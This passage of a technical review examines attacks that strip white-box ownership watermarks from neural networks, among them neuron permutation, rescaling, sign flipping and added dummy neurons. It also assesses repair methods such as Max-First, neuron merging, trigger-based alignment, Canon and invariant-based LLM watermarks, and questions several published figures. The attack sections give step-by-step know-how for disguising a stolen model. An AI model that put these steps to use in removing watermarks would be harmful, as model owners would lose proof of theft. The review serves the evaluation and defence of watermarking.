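RIGA surprisingly kept two-thirds of its bits correct after permutation alone, even though the group had marked the third convolutional layer of Inception-V3, where an attacker can reorder the neurons before it. If the message had 160 bits, an unrelated model would match that many only about once in 40,000 tries. As in the heavy-pruning tests, some of the signature may come from the trained extractor itself, even when its input is in the wrong order. The surviving bits would then be weaker evidence.

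The 22.05% for Passport-aware Normalization is also lower than expected. DeepIPR computes its signs in much the same way and lost nearly half its bits to rescaling, even though its group normalisation forces the attacker to use the same factor for a whole group of channels. Yan and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that in many filters trained with Passport-aware Normalization, most incoming channels push the average response in the same direction. Multiplying those channels by positive factors would then usually leave the sign of the average unchanged.

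The share of the network an attacker has to change depends on the type of rewriting. Rescaling fewer than 10% of the neurons completely erased the message in the Uchida et al. watermark, while permutation and sign flipping had to be applied to more neurons. A single heavily rescaled filter can outweigh all the others in the average the owner reads, whereas flipping the signs of 10% of the filters reduces the mark's contribution to that average by only a fifth.

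### When the passport fails before the signature

For the two passport schemes, the owner also checks that the model works with the secret passport. This second check turned out to be much more fragile than the signature. Yan and colleagues changed a growing share of the neurons in the model marked with Passport-aware Normalization:

| Share of neurons changed | BER | Accuracy of the released model | Accuracy with the passport |
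|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 74.68% | 72.73% |
| 1/16 | 8.04% | 74.68% | 1.00% |
| 1/8 | 16.46% | 74.68% | 1.00% |
| 1/4 | 30.28% | 74.68% | 1.00% |
| 1/2 | 45.83% | 74.68% | 1.00% |
| All | 50.96% | 74.68% | 1.00% |

With one neuron in sixteen changed, 92% of the signature's bits were still correct, which is overwhelming evidence of copying for a message of this length. The passport's accuracy had already fallen to 1%. A network that gives the same answer for every image would also score 1%, because CIFAR-100 has the same number of test images in each of its 100 classes.

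The two checks respond differently because errors accumulate only in the accuracy test. The owner computes each bit from one filter and a fixed passport, so damage to one filter does not affect the bits of other filters in the same layer. The accuracy test runs real images through the whole network, so a few wrong scales in an early layer distort the input to every later layer. The passport branch also has stored means, standard deviations and two small trained layers that no longer fit the rewritten filters.

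But changes in neighbouring layers also corrupt the bits. If only the changed filters gave random bits, changing a quarter of the neurons would make about 12.5% of the bits wrong. The measured error rate is 30.28%, more than twice that, presumably because every filter also receives channels that the attacker has reordered or rescaled in the previous layer.

A judge who required both tests would reject the owner's claim after a very light attack, while one who accepted the signature alone would uphold it until the attacker had changed about half the neurons. At that point, the BER of 45.83% just passes the threshold of 45.79%. Zhang and colleagues recommended relying on the signature when a thief retrains the model for another task, and that would help here too. But since the attack doesn't reduce accuracy, a thief has no reason to stop before changing every neuron, and then the signature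 also fails.

DeepIPR's passport did no better, with its accuracy falling from 67.89% to 1.13% after rescaling, 1.77% after permutation, 4.91% after sign flipping and 0.30% after all three together. Sign flipping did the least harm, which fits the algebra because it reverses only the shift.

### A message that comes out inverted

Sign flipping made 106 of the 160 bits (66.25%) wrong in Uchida and colleagues' watermark. Inverting every extracted bit therefore lowers the bit error rate (BER) to 33.75%, well below the threshold of 43.86%. About one unrelated model in 20,000 would match this closely by chance, with its bits either as extracted or inverted.

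A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the marked layer has 64 filters, as in most of Uchida and colleagues' experiments, and the random draw flips 36 of them. The mark had shifted all 64 filters in the same direction. After the attack, 28 still carry that shift and 36 carry its opposite, so the average shift becomes (28 − 36)/64, or minus one-eighth, of its former size. A weighted sum that was 7.6 from zero is now about 1 from zero on the wrong side. Ordinary differences between filters typically move a sum by about 2, which masks much of the remaining shift but not all of it, so about 65% of the bits come out wrong.

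If the draw had flipped 28 filters instead of 36, the remainder would have had the right sign and only about 35% of the bits would have been wrong. By the same calculation, about a third of random draws would leave the BER below the published threshold. Sign flipping alone is therefore unreliable against this scheme unless the thief flips exactly half the filters, which is easy to do.

A rate of 66.25% is too far from 50% to count as removal under the criterion that Yan and colleagues set in 2022. Under the rescaled measure of 2023, it becomes about 76% and does count, because that measure sets only an upper limit on the rate. An owner who tests both the string and its inverse would still recognise the model, but has to announce the double test before seeing the result, because it doubles the rate of false alarms from 5% to 10% at the published threshold.

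Sign flipping had a similar but milder effect on DeepSigns. It made 59.38% of the bits wrong, so inverting the string gives a bit error rate of 40.62%, which passes because it is below the 42.68% threshold. Adding permutation and rescaling brought the bit error rate before inversion to 50.63% for both schemes, so inverting the string no longer helps.

### Extraction that stops after neurons are added

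When Yan and colleagues added dummy neurons, the size mismatch stopped every extraction procedure except that of Greedy Residuals. The software failed more than the watermark did. The owner can see that the layer has, say, 67 neurons instead of 64, and a court would hardly clear a suspect because a program reported a size mismatch. The group's abstract concludes only that the nine schemes "require amendments to their verification procedures". The more important test is whether a simple amendment is enough.

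Yan and colleagues tried a repair rule called Max-First, inspired by how Greedy Residuals keeps only large weights. For each layer, the owner computes the average magnitude of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The owner then removes the neurons with the smallest averages until the layer is back to its original size, and runs the usual extraction.

The rule relies on dummy neurons having small weights, but the attacker chooses those weights. For example, the owner of the network 3·ReLU(2x) + 4·ReLU(−x) uses the key rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) to read the bits 1, 1 from its incoming weights. The attacker adds two dummy neurons, 7·ReLU(5x) − 3.5·ReLU(10x), which always sum to zero. The weights of each genuine neuron average 2.5 in absolute value, while those of the two dummies average 6 and 6.75, so Max-First removes both genuine neurons and keeps both dummies. The owner now gets 5 −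 10 = −5 and 5 + 10 = 15, and reads 0, 1.

A single mistake can also affect many bits. If Max-First removes a genuine neuron near the start of a layer and keeps a dummy near the end, every neuron between them moves by one place, and the owner multiplies their weights by the wrong numbers in the key. This may be why so few dummies were enough. The group reports that adding fewer than 5% extra neurons, or about three in a layer of 64, pushed the error rate above 50% in most cases.

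The following table gives the results by scheme. For all schemes except Greedy Residuals, the error rates are those after Max-First.

| Scheme | Original procedure on the enlarged model | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uchida et al. | Cannot run | Above 50% with fewer than 5% extra neurons |
| DeepSigns | Cannot run | 47.59% with split neurons |
| Passport-aware Normalization | Cannot run | Shown in a graph |
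| DeepIPR | Cannot run | 51.25% with 50% extra neurons |
| RIGA | Cannot run | Shown in a graph |
| Greedy Residuals | Runs | 57.57% with groups that cancel out |
| IPR-GAN | Cannot run | At least 44.14% |
| Lottery Verification | Cannot run | Described both as badly distorted and as robust |
| IPR-IC | Cannot run | 56.95% with groups that cancel out, 52.60% with split neurons |

Greedy Residuals still runs because its procedure always builds the same number of residuals, however many weights the layer has. The extra weights enter the sequence that the owner pools, which changes the groups of neighbouring weights and puts the attacker's numbers in some of them. The procedure returns 256 bits as usual, but they are noise. This is arguably worse for the owner than an error, because nothing in the output shows that something has gone wrong.

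### Did DeepSigns survive the split neurons?

The graphs in the 2023 paper show rescaled error rates, in which 50% marks the decision threshold, but the text gives error rates without labeling them as raw or rescaled. The difference affects the verdict for DeepSigns, but not for most other schemes.

The 47.59% figure seems to be a rescaled rate, since 47.59% of 160 bits is not a whole number, while 65 wrong bits out of 160 give a raw rate of 40.63%, which rescales to exactly 47.59%. If 47.59% were the raw rate, it would be above the scheme's threshold of 42.68% and the mark would be gone. The figure for Greedy Residuals also fits rescaling, since 129 wrong bits out of 256 rescale to 57.57%. DeepIPR's 51.25% is exactly 82 out of 160 without rescaling, so the text seems to mix raw and rescaled figures.

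On this reading, DeepSigns narrowly survived the neuron splitting once the owner repaired the layer sizes, although Yan and colleagues write that the attack completely confused its verification. About one unrelated model in 90 would match equally well by chance. The result would still fit their more cautious summary that most of the rescaled rates exceeded 50%.

A side experiment points the same way. The group also tried dummy neurons on DeepJudge, a test for copied models that uses no watermark and instead measures the distance between the hidden outputs of two models. A distance below a set limit marks the suspect as a copy. These are the four distances after Max-First:

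| DeepJudge distance | Limit | Zero weights | Groups that cancel out | Split neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron output | 1.79 | 3.82 | 259.20 | 0.03 |
| Neuron activation | 6.14 | 113.78 | 8.1 | 1.31 |
| Layer output | 6.89 | 8.16 | 1,309.98 | 1.61 |
| Layer activation | 3.01 | 3.17 | 7.97 | 0.88 |

DeepJudge fails to recognise the stolen model with two kinds of dummy neuron. With split neurons, however, all four distances stayed below their limits, so DeepJudge would have identified the stolen model, although Yan and colleagues conclude that it fails. The likely reason is that DeepJudge, like DeepSigns, uses activations, and a split neuron's copies have the same activation as the original, so the owner loses little by keeping one copy and discarding the rest.

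The distance of 0.03 also raises a doubt about the set-up. The attack as described shuffles the neurons in every enlarged layer, which should have produced large differences in a neuron-by-neuron comparison. The order of the neurons must therefore have stayed largely intact in this test.

### Lottery Verification and the missing shuffle

The 2023 paper's claims about Lottery Verification are hard to reconcile. It reports that adding 1% dummy neurons made the QR code undecodable and that a large distortion remained after the repair. But it also says that the scheme stays robust once Max-First has restored the layer sizes, and would be more robust than the others if its design handled the mismatch properly.

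Two different criteria may explain part of the contradiction, because a scanner can fail to read a code that still has few enough wrong squares to pass the decision threshold.

Even so, the remark can't apply to an attack that includes shuffling. In the 2022 experiment, shuffling alone gave Lottery Verification a BER of 48.39%, and removing dummy neurons doesn't restore the order of the others. If the repaired code was robust, the attacker must have left the original neurons roughly in place. A thief would have no reason to do that, so the result gives the owner of a pruned network little assurance.

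### How much weight the two studies can bear

The same group wrote both papers, with five authors in 2022 and four of those five in 2023. The 2023 paper seems to test a new attack on the same marked models, because all nine of its scores match those in the 2022 paper to two decimal places. Any mistake in reproducing a scheme would therefore affect both studies.

The 2022 experiments seem to have used one marked model for each scheme and, at least in some cases, one run of each attack. All the error rates for Uchida et al. and DeepSigns correspond to whole numbers of wrong bits out of 160, and those for Greedy Residuals to whole numbers out of 256. Averages over several runs would rarely come out that way, although the text calls one of the Greedy Residuals figures an average. Repeating the attack with new random draws would have taken very little computing and shown how much the results vary.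 Such variation matters most for sign flipping, where the result depends on how many filters the draw flips.

Several figures in the 2022 paper also disagree with one another:

| Scheme | In the main table | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| RIGA, BER after all three rewritings | 49.78% | 49.47% |
| IPR-GAN, BER after all three rewritings | 52.46% | 52.34% |
| Passport-aware Normalization, BER after all three rewritings | 51.73% | 50.96% |
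| Passport-aware Normalization, accuracy of the released model | 74.78% | 74.68% |
| Lottery Verification, network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-20 |

None of these differences is large enough to change a verdict. The authors seem to have run some experiments more than once and reported different runs, or copied figures carelessly.

The networks are small by current standards. The largest combines ResNet-50 with an LSTM, several of the others classify 32 × 32 pixel images, and none is a large language model. The attack should also work on larger networks, because the identities hold for a layer of any width. However, the experiments do not show whether an owner could hide a more redundant message in a larger model.

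The 2022 results are credible mainly because they agree with the algebra in detail. Broken extraction code would not have produced error rates of exactly 0% for rescaling in the three schemes that ignore size, seven wrong bits in the one scheme that nearly ignores it, and error rates of about 50% wherever order or sign matters. The 2023 results have less of this support. The size mismatches follow directly from the definitions, but the error rates after repair depend on one rule for removing neurons and on whether the attacker shuffled the remaining ones.

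### Independent tests of the rewriting attacks

Lukas and colleagues had already found independently that permutation removes DeepSigns. The broadest replication of the dummy-neuron attack is *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, for which Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reimplemented all nine schemes. They mainly wanted to recover the watermark messages, but they had to damage them first, and they published the attacked models' scores.

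The experiments used four image classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNet, Inception-V3 and DenseNet) trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attack added 20% or 50% dummy neurons to every eligible layer of each classifier by five methods: neurons with zero weights, groups of neurons that cancel each other out, split neurons, and two mixtures of these. It also reordered neurons and rescaled them by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 at one selected place in the network. Accuracy did not change in any run.

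The table covers 40 attacked models per scheme. The published similarity scores are all multiples of 1/128, which is consistent with a 128-bit message. The table lists them as BER, which assumes that each score is the fraction of matching bits.

| Scheme | Lowest BER | Highest BER |
|---|---|---|
| Uchida et al. | 39.1% | 60.2% |
| DeepSigns | 39.1% | 57.0% |
| Passport-aware Normalization | 39.8% | 55.5% |
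| DeepIPR | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| RIGA | 38.3% | 55.5% |
| Greedy Residuals | 35.9% | 56.3% |
| IPR-GAN | 40.6% | 56.3% |
| Lottery Verification | 43.0% | 60.9% |
| IPR-IC | 40.6% | 62.5% |

The low figures are not evidence that a watermark survived, even though some would pass the thresholds that the Fudan group published. With 128 random bits, the BER typically varies by about 4.4 points on either side of 50%, and the lowest of 40 results will usually be near 40%. Even the 35.9% for Greedy Residuals is unremarkable among several hundred results.

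The figures for DeepIPR and RIGA need a different explanation. DeepIPR has the same BER in all 40 models, across four networks and every kind of attack. RIGA's BER differs between networks, but within each network it is the same for all five methods and both amounts of dummy neurons. Different random rewritings should scramble a message differently, so the BER should vary. Most likely, extraction failed on the enlarged layers and the program compared the signature with a fixed string. If so, these results confirm that the extraction procedures stop working, but they don't measure how much of the message remains.

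Three of the other reimplementations differ from the published schemes. IPR-GAN protects image generators and IPR-IC protects captioning models, but Jiang and colleagues applied both to digit classifiers. Lottery Verification stores a QR code, but they appear to have used an ordinary bit string, since their scores come in steps of 1/128 and even the smallest QR code has 441 squares. They therefore tested the general idea of reading signs or masks in a fixed order rather than the systems the designers built.

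The replication is reasonably direct for the remaining four schemes: Uchida et al., DeepSigns, Greedy Residuals and Passport-aware Normalization. It covers dummy neurons combined with some permutation and rescaling. Jiang and colleagues did not test sign flipping, so the Fudan measurements of it have no independent check beyond the proof.

*DeepEclipse* (2024), by Pegoraro and colleagues, presents another way of disguising a marked model, in two versions. The basic version is meant to defeat an owner who follows the standard procedure, and the advanced one an owner who inspects the whole model and runs extra computations on it. Pegoraro and colleagues conclude that *DeepEclipse* reduced detection to random guessing for several white-box schemes while the models kept their accuracy. They report this result for the schemes as a group, so it supports the general finding that a thief can hide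 a white-box mark with little effort, but it doesn't establish this for any particular one of the nine.

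## Attempts to recover the message after rewriting

An owner could read the signature again by removing any dummy neurons the attacker added and restoring the order, scale and sign of the genuine ones. Published methods can remove dummy neurons without the original model. The evidence that owners can restore order, scale and sign is much weaker, unless they compare the suspect model with the original or prepared secret inputs before releasing the original.

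### Finding dummy neurons by their weights

Yan and colleagues tried to defend against their own dummy-neuron attack, with defenders who knew more or less about it. The least informed defender knows only that the model contains dummy neurons, and searches for neurons with unusual weights. This defender joins each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one long list and compares the lists within a layer in one of two ways:

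- Clustering sorts the neurons into groups with similar lists. The defender treats the abnormal group as dummies.
- Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the lists vary most. The defender flags the neurons that lie furthest out.

Both methods were better at finding neurons with zero weights than the other kinds. Split neurons were the hardest to find because their weights follow the same distribution as those of genuine neurons. But even a perfect search would restore only the number of neurons, not their original order or scale, which the attacker also changes.

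### Merging neurons with proportional weights

A better-informed defender knows exactly how the attack works but doesn't have the original model. In the first layer with dummy neurons, all members of a group have proportional incoming weights, even after rescaling. In later layers, the dummies of the previous layer hide this pattern, but it reappears once the defender has removed them. The defender therefore works from the first hidden layer to the last:

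1. Divide each neuron's incoming weights by their overall length, and put neurons with identical results into the same bucket.
2. Merge each bucket into one neuron with these normalised incoming weights. Its outgoing weights are the sum of the members' outgoing weights, each multiplied by the length of that member's incoming weights.
3. Remove the merged neuron if its outgoing weights are all zero.

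The published pseudocode never copies the weights of the first neuron in a bucket, so it would delete every genuine neuron without a duplicate. The experiments presumably used a corrected version.

For example, adding the dummy pair 7·ReLU(5x) − 3.5·ReLU(10x) to the network 3·ReLU(2x) + 4·ReLU(−x) gives four neurons with incoming weights 2, −1, 5 and 10. Normalising these weights gives 1, −1, 1 and 1. The three neurons with weight 1 merge into one with an outgoing weight of 3 × 2 + 7 × 5 − 3.5 × 10 = 6. The resulting network, 6·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(−x), has two neurons and computes the original function.

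The incoming weights are now (1, −1) instead of (2, −1), or (−1, 1) if the attacker shuffled the neurons. With the key rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the shuffled weights give −2 and 0, so the owner reads 0, 1 instead of 1, 1.

Yan and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. No dummy neurons remained after merging, but none of the nine watermarks passed its threshold. The last column below shows raw BER, calculated from their rescaled figures and the published thresholds.

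| Scheme | Rescaled BER after merging | Raw BER |
|---|---|---|
| Uchida et al. | 52.99% | 46.5% |
| DeepSigns | 52.74% | 45.0% |
| Passport-aware Normalization | 54.59% | 50.0% |
| DeepIPR | 57.42% | 53.1% |
| RIGA | 54.83% | 46.9% |
| Greedy Residuals | 51.79% | 45.3% |
| IPR-GAN | 62.37% | 52.3% |
| Lottery Verification | 54.45% | 37.6% |
| IPR-IC | 53.76% | 49.7% |

Yan and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the lost scale, since the defender doesn't know which rescaling factors the attacker used. But rescaling alone caused no errors in IPR-GAN, Lottery Verification or IPR-IC, so in those schemes the remaining errors must come mainly from the order of the neurons, which merging doesn't restore.

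The merging step also requires exact matches. A thief who trained the model briefly after adding the dummies would probably make this step fail, because neurons with different outgoing weights receive different updates and would no longer match.

### Restoring the order with secret inputs

*Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2021), published before the dummy-neuron attack, describes how to restore the neurons' original order. The owner recognises each neuron by its responses to secret images, called triggers, because reordering does not change those responses.

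The owner prepares the triggers in three steps:

1. Record the marked layer's outputs on training images and choose a few typical levels. Li and colleagues used two, 0 and 2.5.
2. Give each neuron a code, which is a sequence of 160 levels in their tests. The codes should differ from one another in many positions.
3. Create one trigger for each position in the code. The owner keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image until every neuron's output is close to the level that its code requires.

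For trigger t, the third step minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(y_n(\mathrm{trigger}_t)-c_{n,t}\big)^2$$

where N is the number of neurons, y_n is the output of neuron n, and c_{n,t} is the level its code requires at position t. In a convolutional layer, the owner reads the output at one fixed position in the channel.

In a dispute, the owner runs the triggers through the suspect model, rounds each output to the nearest level and assigns each neuron to the closest code. The owner then puts the neurons back in order and extracts the signature as usual. None of this changes the protected model, so its accuracy stays the same.

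Ordinary images do not work as triggers. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, alignment accuracy was 1.0% with training images and 98.4% with specially generated ones. If these figures are shares of correctly identified neurons, 98.4% means 126 of the layer's 128. The other two may have been among the roughly 2% of neurons that Li and colleagues note always gave zero.

The alignment tests used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with three of the nine schemes and one other scheme. Without alignment, every attack that included reordering reduced the verification success rate to 0%. The next table gives the success rates after alignment for ResNet-18, averaged over three image datasets.

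| Attack | Uchida et al. | DeepIPR | Greedy Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 95.5% | 95.1% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuning and reordering | 90.3% | 75.2% | 87.4% |
| Pruning neurons and reordering | 74.3% | 76.5% | 82.6% |

For these results, the owner optimised the triggers on the original model and on three fine-tuned and three pruned versions of it. With triggers optimised on the original alone, the success rate for Uchida et al. after fine-tuning and reordering was only 69.4%.

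Li and colleagues write that up to 40% of a code's positions could flip without preventing correct identification, but their formula gives only an upper limit on what a code could correct. Among any 64 two-level codes of length 160, at least two differ in no more than 81 positions, so 41 badly placed errors can make the wrong code the closest. The guaranteed tolerance is therefore at most 40 errors, or 25% of the positions.

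If an attacker reorders the neurons in every layer, the owner also needs triggers for the layer before the marked one. For the Uchida et al. watermark, only the order of that earlier layer matters.

Alignment restores only the neurons' order. Rescaling can also interfere with the codes. For example, a factor of 0.4 turns an output of 2.5 into 1, which the owner would round to 0. Li and colleagues suggest normalising the parameters first or using fewer levels, but two levels is already the minimum. They report no tests of rescaling, sign flipping or dummy neurons.

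Lottery Verification might benefit most, because rescaling and sign flipping don't affect its message. However, nobody seems to have tried alignment on it.

### Removing redundant channels throughout a network

Jiang and colleagues developed Canon, a procedure for repairing networks with branches and shortcuts. It identifies dummy neurons by their outputs instead of their weights, and updates every later layer that uses those outputs. The owner follows four steps:

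1. **Probe the model.** Run a fixed set of inputs through it and record each channel's average output after normalisation and ReLU.
2. **Find redundant channels.** Group channels that are active on the same inputs, and keep them together only if the ratio between their outputs is nearly constant.
3. **Merge or drop each group.** Multiply each channel's outgoing weights by its ratio to a chosen representative and add them up. If the sum is close to zero in every later layer that receives the group, drop the whole group. Otherwise, keep the representative and give it the combined weights.
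4. **Rewrite the later layers.** If the matrix M expresses the old channels in terms of the remaining ones, replace the weights W of each receiving layer with WM.

The last step preserves the output because

$$W y_{\mathrm{old}} = W(My_{\mathrm{new}}) = (WM)y_{\mathrm{new}}$$

As in the attack, branches joined by a shortcut must share one channel layout, while parallel branches can each have their own M.

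If the example network with its two dummies is probed with 1, −1 and 2, the neurons with incoming weights 2, 5 and 10 are active on the same two probes, with outputs in the ratio 1 : 2.5 : 5. If the owner keeps the first of these neurons, its combined outgoing weight is 3 + 7 × 2.5 − 3.5 × 5 = 3, which gives exactly the original network. If the owner keeps the one with weight 5, the network becomes 1.2·ReLU(5x) + 4·ReLU(−x). Both networks compute the same function, so without the original the owner can't tell which incoming weight is correct.

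Canon's repair cannot carry a changed layout across attention or layer normalisation, because both mix channels. The transformer networks used for language models contain both, so Canon could repair only the parts between them. Jiang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. A repair typically took about ten seconds, and most took less than a minute.

### What the 100% recovery rate measures

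Jiang and colleagues report that Canon recovered the watermark in every test. They checked this with a certificate that requires the owner's original model. The certificate pairs each filter in the repaired marked layers with the most similar original filter, and passes if every pair differs by less than a set tolerance. The comparison allows for a different filter order and, optionally, for positive rescaling.

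In the main tests, on MNIST, the certificate passed for all 360 attacked models, and the extraction score reported afterward was always the same as the original model's. The certificate also passed for another 180 ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-100, some of which had at least twice their original number of channels.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the normal extraction procedures on the repaired models without aligning them to the original. For each scheme and network, the table gives the lowest and highest BER over the ten attacked models, converted from the researchers' similarity scores. The certificate passed in all of these cases.

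| Scheme | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet | Inception-V3 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida et al. | 40–58% | 47–56% | 41–53% | 41–56% |
| DeepSigns | 48–61% | 43–50% | 43–55% | 42–52% |
| Passport-aware Normalization | 39–54% | 44–55% | 45–55% | 45–60% |
| DeepIPR | 39–64% | 39–66% | 45–67% | 44–56% |
| RIGA | 0–2% | 8–10% | 2–3% | 4–5% |
| Greedy Residuals | 42–50% | 45–56% | 43–55% | 44–60% |
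| IPR-GAN | 45–55% | 45–48% | 42–50% | 41–53% |
| Lottery Verification | 50–52% | 53–56% | 50–55% | 48–50% |
| IPR-IC | 47–54% | 44–52% | 43–56% | 44–61% |

For eight schemes, the signature remained unreadable without the original model. Canon can remove the dummy neurons on its own, as Jiang and colleagues say, but it doesn't restore the original order and scale, and the 100% figure depends on a comparison with the original model. Whether Canon can restore signs is unknown, because the attack didn't include sign flipping and the certificate doesn't account for it.

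A supplementary test on ResNet-18 left out the deliberate reordering and rescaling. After Canon removed zero-weight neurons or groups of neurons that cancel out, the owner could read the signature without errors in five schemes: Uchida et al., DeepSigns, IPR-GAN and both passport schemes. IPR-IC had 7% of its bits wrong, and Greedy Residuals and Lottery Verification had 43–49% wrong. When the attack split neurons instead, every scheme except RIGA had at least 37% of its bits wrong. Merging the copies of a split neuron can itself change the neuron's position or scale.

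RIGA's low error rates are not convincing evidence of recovery, because the trained extractor may be producing much of the message itself, as in the earlier tests. Jiang and colleagues did not report running the extractor on unrelated models, which would have tested this.

The error rate of 40–58% for Uchida et al. is also odd. If the repaired filters match the originals apart from their order and moderate rescaling, their average should be nearly unchanged, and the owner should be able to read most of the bits. The discrepancy suggests that the reimplementation averages the weights differently, or that the certificate does not capture some of the remaining differences.

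The study did not test fine-tuning after the attack. Training would make the outputs of duplicate channels diverge and the repaired weights differ from the originals. The tolerances might allow for small changes, but the published results don't show how much training it would take to exceed them.

### Marking a quantity that rewriting leaves unchanged

An owner could avoid repair by putting the message in a quantity that the attacker's rewritings don't change. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to transformers. A language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token (a word or part of a word). Its attention layers multiply these rows by a query matrix W_q and a key matrix W_k, then multiply the results together to determine how strongly tokens influence one another.

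An attacker can multiply W_q by any invertible matrix B and W_k by the transpose of B's inverse. Both matrices then look completely different, but for an embedding row e the product is the same:

$$(eW_qB)\big(eW_k(B^{-1})^{T}\big)^{T}=eW_qBB^{-1}W_k^{T}e^{T}=eW_qW_k^{T}e^{T}$$

Reordering the numbers in each embedding also leaves the product unchanged, because the attacker must reorder the rows of W_q and W_k to match.

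If the owner could read a message entirely from such products, it would need no repair. The scheme by Guo and colleagues relies on them only in part. The owner computes invariants from some tokens, then changes a few numbers in the embeddings of 50 other tokens so that secret combinations of those numbers and the invariants add up to about zero. The changed numbers are ordinary weights that an attacker can reorder, so before extraction the owner restores their order by comparing the suspect model's embeddings with those of the original.

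For each of the 50 positions, the owner compares the secret combination with results from random keys and checks whether it is among the 20% closest to zero. The mark counts as present if at least 30 positions pass. Multiplying all the results by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, so the owner does not have to restore a common scale.

The product above is a single number for each token, but the published algorithm treats it as a list of numbers. The algorithm doesn't make clear how the owner computes this list, and whether every number in it is invariant depends on that computation.

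Guo and colleagues marked Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B without retraining them:

- **Quantisation.** After they reduced the weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4, detection stayed at 100%, except for 84% in one setting of Gemma-2B.
- **Pruning.** Detection was close to 100% after they removed 10% of the neurons. Once they had removed more than 30%, the models' accuracy fell sharply.
- **Fine-tuning.** After training on up to 100,000 examples, between 64% and 100% of the positions still ranked in the top 20%.

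The paper lists the scheme as resistant to reordering, rescaling and multiplication by invertible matrices, but reports no measured detection rates for these attacks. The claim is based on the algebra and on using the original model to recover the order. The paper does not list adding dummy neurons as an attack.

### Comparing the suspect with the original model

The best-informed defender that Yan and colleagues consider also has the original marked model. They argue that this defender can restore the watermark by comparing parameters to recover the order and scale, but they give no experimental results.

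The owner could compare the rewritten network with the original layer by layer. After removing any dummy neurons, the owner matches each remaining neuron with the original neuron whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction. The ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths gives the scale, and vectors that point in exactly opposite directions indicate a sign flip. The owner undoes these changes, adjusts the next layer accordingly and repeats the process there.

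There is good evidence that owners can recover the order of neurons. *Find the Lady* (2023), by De Sousa Trias and colleagues, reports a success rate of 100% on all nine networks after reordering alone. When further changes reduced the models' performance, the rate typically stayed above 97%, but it fell to about 60% for YOLO-v5n, an object detector.

If the owner can align the suspect model with the original and thousands of weights agree almost exactly, that is overwhelming evidence of copying. Canon's certificate is a test of this kind. Extracting the watermark's signature afterwards adds little evidence that the models are related.

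A direct comparison still needs the repair first, as DeepJudge's failures with two kinds of dummy neuron show.

Close agreement also doesn't show who copied whom. A thief could present the rewritten model as the original and accuse the owner. An owner who had deposited a timestamped cryptographic fingerprint of the original could settle the dispute without a watermark. Without that record, a signature containing the owner's name would help, but only if the thief could not have forged a key that extracts a different name.

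The watermark is more useful when both parties started from the same public model. Similar weights then prove little, but a signature that one party added later can show which version the suspect model came from. The watermark is also more useful for tracing a leak, if the owner gives every customer a differently marked copy. Guo and colleagues designed one version of their scheme for this, and in one setting they could still identify the customers after averaging up to eight copies of Llama3-8B.

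Even in that scheme, the original is still important evidence. If two people claim the same model, Guo and colleagues would favour the one who can produce both an unmarked original and a version with only one mark.

### How repair can create a false match

The choices an owner makes during repair could themselves produce the desired signature. Suppose a scheme reads the signs of 160 normalisation scales as bits, and the message is "this is my signature", which contains 77 ones. If an unrelated model has 80 positive and 80 negative scales, an owner who could put them in any order could match 157 bits, for a bit error rate (BER) of 1.9%. An owner who could also choose the signs could make any model match perfectly.

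The owner must therefore determine the order, scale and sign without using the signature. Even then, trying several repairs and reporting the best raises the false-alarm rate. For example, if the rate is 5% for one attempt, it rises to 64% for 20 independent attempts.

None of the three repair studies reports how often repair followed by extraction produces a match on unrelated models. Jiang and colleagues ran Canon on unattacked marked models, and it removed no parameters and changed no layer's shape. This shows that the repair does little harm to an intact model, but not that it would avoid a false match on an unrelated one. Their fallback test for cases without a certificate doesn't show this either, because it measures how much the match improved after repair instead of using a fixed false-alarm rate.

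Guo and colleagues calculated the risk of naming the wrong customer. With 100,000 customers and a requirement of 30 matching positions out of 50, the chance that at least one wrong key passes is 0.007%. Lowering the requirement to 28, as they suggest for Gemma-2B, raises that chance to 0.2%. Both figures assume that a wrong key matches at each position independently with exactly 20% probability.

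Li and colleagues' alignment reduces the owner's freedom if the triggers and codes exist before the dispute, because they then determine a single order for the neurons. But the owner creates triggers by adjusting images without changing the network's weights, so a dishonest claimant could do the same with somebody else's model and choose codes that put its neurons in a convenient order. A judge would therefore need proof that the triggers, codes and extraction key existed before the claimant saw the suspect model.
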